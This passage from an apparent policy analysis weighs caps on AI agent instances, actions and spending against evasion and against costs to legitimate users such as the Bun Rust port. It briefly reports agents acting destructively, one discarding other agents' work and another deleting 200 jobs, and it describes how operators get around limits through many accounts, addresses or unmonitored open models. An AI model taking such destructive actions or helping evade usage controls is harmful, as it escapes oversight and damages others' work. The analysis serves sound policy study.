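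A government could also require every company that hosts open-weight models to count tokens and enforce the same limits that the models' developers do. That would cover customers who buy tokens instead of renting chips. It would not cover hosts outside the law's jurisdiction, and unless hosts shared information, an operator could get around the limits by opening an account with each one.

Services that receive messages can limit them even if the agent runs on a private computer, because it still has to send its emails to somebody's mail server. However, operators can get around a limit on each network address by using many addresses, just as they can split traffic across accounts. An operator with 10,000 addresses can send 960,000 messages a day at human speed. Addresses are also poor evidence of who is behind the traffic. Most of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot,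 a Chinese company, appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

A service can avoid the problem by counting attempts on each target instead of by each visitor. For example, a website's cap on failed passwords for one account holds whether the guesses come from one address or 10,000. The same approach could limit how many strangers' messages reach one person's inbox in a day, or how many changes a volunteer has to review for one open-source project.

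Limits of this kind work best against an attacker who wants one particular target, because that attacker has to keep returning to it. They do little against someone who sends one message to each of a million people. To limit bulk fraud, a mail server would have to detect that the messages come from the same operator, perhaps from their similarity, but agents can write each one differently.

### Moving to what the cap leaves out

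Under a cap on instances, an operator can switch to fewer copies of a stronger model. The equal-cost comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests how much the operator would lose by switching. The table compares five copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with teams of the small model on three of the tasks where the small model won.

| Task | Small model | Score | Five Sol agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysics | 40 agents | 29.0 | 19.7 |
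| Formal proofs | 80 agents | 52.0 | 47.9 |
| Machine learning | 30 agents | 86.9 | 84.6 |

A cap of five instances would lead an operator to switch from the small model to Sol. The operator's score would fall by about a third on the geophysics task, but by only 8% on the proofs and 3% on the machine-learning task. On the tasks where five Sol agents did better for the same money, the cap would not have lowered the score.

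Customers can also switch to models that nobody monitors. Until recently, this meant accepting much worse results, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

This kind of shift would leave defenders with less information. Anthropic was able to discover the espionage campaign of September 2025 because the hackers' requests passed through its servers. By AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 gets about as far in a simulated network as a Claude model released two months after that campaign was discovered. A similar group could therefore probably use an open model today, and only its 30 targets and any cloud company it used would be able to notice. A provider that sets a very low limit may drive such groups away without reducing what they do.

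It is hard to tell how many users would leave for open-weight models. Moonshot has one of the best such models, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, it still used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send its customers' questions to Claude. This suggests that some users will make a considerable effort to stay with a better model. The same may be true of criminals, since Anthropic was still finding them among its users in August 2026, when capable open models were freely available.

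### A ceiling on skill and published weights

Open weights also undermine capability ceilings, but a regulator can enforce a ceiling before publication by forbidding a developer to release the weights of a model that tests above the set level. Only a few developers can train such models, so the regulator has few decisions to make. A volume limit can't be enforced this way, because nothing in a published file of weights can restrict how many copies people run.

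But a ceiling at expert level would allow developers to publish any model below it. GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through AISI's network test. A regulator who relied on that test would have let Z.ai release the model, and anyone could then have run a thousand copies. Users can also train a published model further, which may raise it above the ceiling.

Ceilings also depend on covering every capable developer. Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models that AISI tested, and American or European rules could not have stopped them from publishing. If one developer anywhere releases a model above the ceiling, everyone has access to its full skill from then on. But the number of copies each person can run still depends on chips, which cost roughly $1.82 an hour for each busy agent running a small model and more for a large one.

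## What would the limits cost people with legitimate uses?

Volume limits mainly burden the people who obey them, because operators who evade them avoid most of the burden. How much compliant users lose depends largely on how many agents their work needs and whether people can check the results as fast as agents produce them.

### Who runs many agents

The best-documented large project is the conversion of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust rules out many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to do the conversion in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, for around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for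 Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released.

He ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days. Each was an automated loop in which agents worked through a list of tasks, such as files to translate or errors to fix. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or 64 agents in total.

Other projects are smaller. Anthropic (2026) describes how Mike Krieger, one of its managers, converted another program into 165,000 lines of new code over a weekend. He used hundreds of agents, but only 12 for the main translation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked a combined 800 hours on a problem in AI safety research, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of a measured gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Using many agents can also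 help in mathematics, as Wang and colleagues' experiments with formal proofs showed.

Security teams use agents to look for flaws in their own software. Since the port, Bun's team has completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. It also continuously runs a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs to make it fail. The fuzzer has tested parts of Bun 100 billion times and passes the bugs it finds to Claude, which has proposed around 15 fixes for people to review. A cap on agents would hardly affect this fuzzing, because the fuzzer is ordinary software and the agent has little to do.

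A cap of 100 instances would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and it would not have affected the Bun port or the nine-agent experiment. But if the cap applied to a whole organisation, as providers' quotas usually do, a company with several hundred engineers would reach it before every engineer had started one agent.

### The Bun port under a tighter cap

Sumner's 11-day port used 50 workflows, but he never ran more than four at once, so a cap of five simultaneous workflows would not have slowed it. A tenfold cut in agents would have left him with six or seven instead of 64.

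Even then, the port would have taken 110 days only if the work divided perfectly. If more agents could shorten only *d* of the 11 days, a tenfold cut gives

10 × d + (11 − d) days

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and fixing the compilation errors took about 12 hours. If having fewer agents had slowed only those two and a half days of work, the port would have taken about 34 days. Agents also worked in parallel on failing tests, so it would probably have taken between 34 and 110 days.

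More agents would not have shortened the rest, because agents often had to wait. Sumner let the slow check of the whole program run only at the start of each round. One search command could freeze the computer's disk for minutes, and some of Bun's stress tests crashed the machine. Agents also got in each other's way, which would have happened less often with six agents than with 64. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent set aside uncommitted work in a folder that many agents shared, and another discarded changes. Sumner had to forbid the commands they had used.

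Even with a delay of one to three months, the port would have been faster than a year of work by three engineers. But Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and a longer port would have needed more of his time. His colleagues would also have had to stop changing Bun or port each change again. He says the realistic alternative was to skip the port and keep fixing bugs one by one, so a tight cap might have stopped the port instead of slowing it.

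A cap on the number of agents also discourages operators from using agents to check work. In Sumner's loops, one agent typically made a change, two looked for faults in it and a fourth applied their corrections. An operator limited to eight agents could run two such groups or have all eight write code without review by other agents, which would produce more code but also more mistakes.

A cap on external actions avoids this problem, because reviewing agents rarely take any. Most of the port happened on one rented computer. The agents saved their work in 6,778 commits, or sets of changes. If they had sent each commit to GitHub separately, they would have taken about 616 external actions a day, six times the output of the person at a desk. A limit at that person's speed would have stretched the commits over 71 working days unless the agents sent them in batches. The token bucket described earlier,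 which allows 380 actions an hour, would have caused little delay. It would have spread the 695 commits from the busiest hour over less than two hours.

### What companies' own caps show

Several companies already cap their employees' use of AI to save money. Bloomberg's Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple cut the daily AI budget for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026 and plans to lower it further for some teams, perhaps to $100. His sources are unnamed people with knowledge of the change, and Apple declined to comment. Some employees told him that few engineers had ever used the full $300. Others took the cut as a sign of wider cost-cutting and worried about layoffs.

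Advertising agencies have made similar rules. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* quotes John Campbell of the agency Roast, which has capped each employee's tokens since March. He believes the cap makes people consider which uses are worthwhile, and it has stopped some of them from giving AI repetitive tasks that ordinary software does better. An executive at Dept, which caps teams instead of individuals, finds that people become inventive under a limit. Opponents worry that caps discourage experiments and argue that agencies should learn what AI can do while it is cheap. Most of this evidence comes from managers who set the caps, and nobody quoted measured the effect on the work.

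The table converts some of these caps into monthly amounts, assuming 21 working days.

| Company | Cap for one person | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |
| Apple, many other staff | $100 a day | $2,100 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool | $1,500 per tool |
| PMG, an advertising agency | $50 a day | $1,050 |
| Tesla | $200 a week | About $870 |

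*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set no limit on tokens. By April 2026, its developers spent an average of $856 a month each on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the caps in the table are above that average, though Tesla's only just. A cap close to the average would affect the heaviest users most. Their output also rose most, though some may have used more AI because they were already productive.

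A project like the Bun port would need an exemption from any of these caps. It cost $15,000 a day, the combined daily allowance of 75 Apple engineers. One engineer limited to $200 a day would have taken 825 days to pay for the whole project. Apple lets employees ask senior leaders for more, and PMG gives staff who hit the limit more than once a larger budget or advice on cheaper models.

A spending cap can also increase the number of agents, because the same money runs more copies of a cheaper model. Apple has told some teams to use cheaper models or models that run on their own devices. TechRadar's *Apple set to slash employee AI token spending* also reports that the British digital bank Revolut has moved from Claude to open-weight models on its own infrastructure, where no outside provider counts its agents.

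### When people check the work

Some legitimate users might lose little under a volume limit because human review already limits their output. If a team can check only 50 changes a day, agents that produce 500 add little to what it can safely use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity much more than the software they released. The study covered more than 100,000 developers and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

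Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI output and human effort complement each other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI output, *H* is human effort, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If *H* stays at 1, raising *A* from 1 to 4 increases output by 25%, and even unlimited AI adds only 26%. A cap that halves *A* from 4 to 2 costs about 3% of output. Halving it from 1 to ½ costs 39%. A limit is therefore cheap for a team with far more AI output than people can handle and expensive for one that has only begun to use AI.

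Agents that work alone also account for only part of the gain. Without them, commits rose 140%. Most of the increase came from tools that work alongside a developer, and a cap on instances would barely affect those tools if it allowed each person a few agents.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, agents produced work faster than people could review it. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests*, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews, that each engineer completes in a month. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as before. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

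The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers by only 1.5. If each reviewer had kept to the old workload, the company could have handled 1.5 times the original volume, about half of what it produced. Instead, it let the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fall from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fall from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

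Other projects also leave much AI-assisted code unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers, and found that colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from people who run fleets of agents. That group's rate had been about 50% in early 2024, before such fleets were in use. The rate for pull requests without AI stayed near 80%.

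A cap would therefore reduce such teams' output by more than the argument about reviewers suggests, although some of the lost output would be code that nobody has read. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but the researchers caution that this measure misses many defects and problems that appear later.

### When a computer can check the work

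The argument about reviewers doesn't apply to work that a computer can check. Bun's tests make more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner read much of the million lines of new code, but he relied mostly on these tests and the reviewing agents to judge it. Nineteen known faults still got through, which his team has fixed. Anthropic recommends such projects for agents partly because tests let the agents work for days without a person judging the results.

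Work such as proving theorems or porting software can use many agents well, and a cap on instances would slow it most. A cap on external actions would slow it much less, because failed attempts stay on the owner's computer.

### Small firms and defenders

Who loses most also depends on whether a limit applies to each employee or each organisation. Under a limit of ten agents per employee, a company with 800 developers could run 8,000 agents, and a person working alone could run ten. Under a limit of 100 per organisation, the person working alone would have plenty, but the company would have one agent for every eight developers.

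Agents are particularly useful to small firms because they can do work that would otherwise require more staff. A licence to run more agents than the limit allows would also cost small firms more relative to their size. If applying for one cost $50,000 in legal work and audits, an invented figure, a company with 800 developers would pay about $63 per developer, while a one-person firm would pay $50,000. Large AI companies might not need a licence if the limits applied only to their customers.

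Limits could slow down defenders but not attackers who ignore the rules. Suppose a company has to check 500 programs for a newly discovered type of flaw, and each check takes an agent four hours. With 100 agents the company would finish in 20 hours, but with a limit of ten it would need more than eight days. An attacker running 100 copies of an open-weight model could search the same programs in 20 hours, or less if they needed to find only one flaw.

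A cap on external actions would spare defenders much of this burden, since scans of a company's own machines would not count toward it. A company that rents its servers would have to prove that it controls them, because otherwise its agents' scans would look like an attack on a cloud provider. A cap on instances or compute would need an exemption for security work, and attackers would try to qualify for it.

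### Higher allowances for verified users

Providers could give larger allowances to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Some advertising agencies do something similar with their own staff. At Brainlabs, employees who reach their spending limit show their work to a department head, who moves them to the next tier if the work is good. This takes some of the manager's time but lets a useful project continue.

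This design weakens the limit for anyone with a verified account, including criminals who buy or steal one. It also offers little protection against accidents. OpenAI and AISI would have qualified for high allowances before the incidents of July 2026, and so would the engineer whose agent deleted 200 jobs. Providers could reduce both risks by raising allowances only for a named project and a set period, but users would have to reapply for each new project.

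### Limits only on irreversible actions

A rule could limit only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages, and leave reading, drafting and calculating unrestricted. Such a rule would barely affect the Bun port, because programmers can restore earlier versions of committed code. Someone would first have to classify the actions, as in the weighting scheme described earlier, and that can be difficult. For example, discarding changes is routine for a programmer, but in Sumner's shared folder it could destroy work that other agents had not yet saved.

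The rule would also permit much of what attackers do before they cause harm. A thousand failed logins or a scan for weaknesses would change nothing on the target. Copying a customer database leaves the original intact, but nobody can take back the copy. The espionage group of September 2025 could have done much of its work under such a limit.

### Allowances that shrink as skill rises

A regulator could combine both kinds of rule by giving agents that do better on skill tests fewer attempts. If an agent succeeds at a harmful task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and the regulator will accept a probability *q* of at least one success, the largest permitted number of attempts is

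n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

rounded down. With *q* set at 10%, the allowances would be as follows.

| Success rate in tests | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 30% | 0 |

At a high enough success rate, the number of attempts allowed falls to zero and the rule becomes a capability ceiling. Below that point, a test that underestimates an agent does less damage than it would under a ceiling alone. If an agent that scored 0.5% really succeeds 5% of the time, the 21 attempts it is allowed give it a 66% chance of success, whereas with unlimited attempts it would almost certainly succeed.

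The allowance still depends on a test that can give misleading results, and it holds the risk to 10% only for a single operator. A hundred operators with 21 attempts each would have 2,100 attempts in total. The scheme would also restrict honest users of the best models most, because an agent that is good at writing software is likely to be good at breaking into it. Sumner, who used a stronger model than the public could get, would have had one of the smallest allowances.

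### A charge instead of a cap

A charge on each external action would let people decide which actions are worth paying for. At five cents each, the 6,778 commits of the Bun port would have cost $339, about 0.2% of the project's other costs. In the earlier example of bulk fraud, where one action in 10,000 finds a victim, the charge would add $500 to the cost of finding each victim. Including the cost of the chips, the fraudster would spend about $650 per victim, so a fraud that took $500 from each person would lose money.

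The charge of five cents per action would hardly affect an attacker who needs only one success, because the 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face would have cost $880. But it would burden legitimate work that needs many cheap actions. A clinic that sent 100,000 appointment reminders, for example, would pay $5,000.

A charge also works poorly when the person who starts the agents doesn't pay the bill. Companies already pay for AI by the token, yet ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then introduced its cap. If criminals used hijacked accounts, the accounts' owners would pay the charge.
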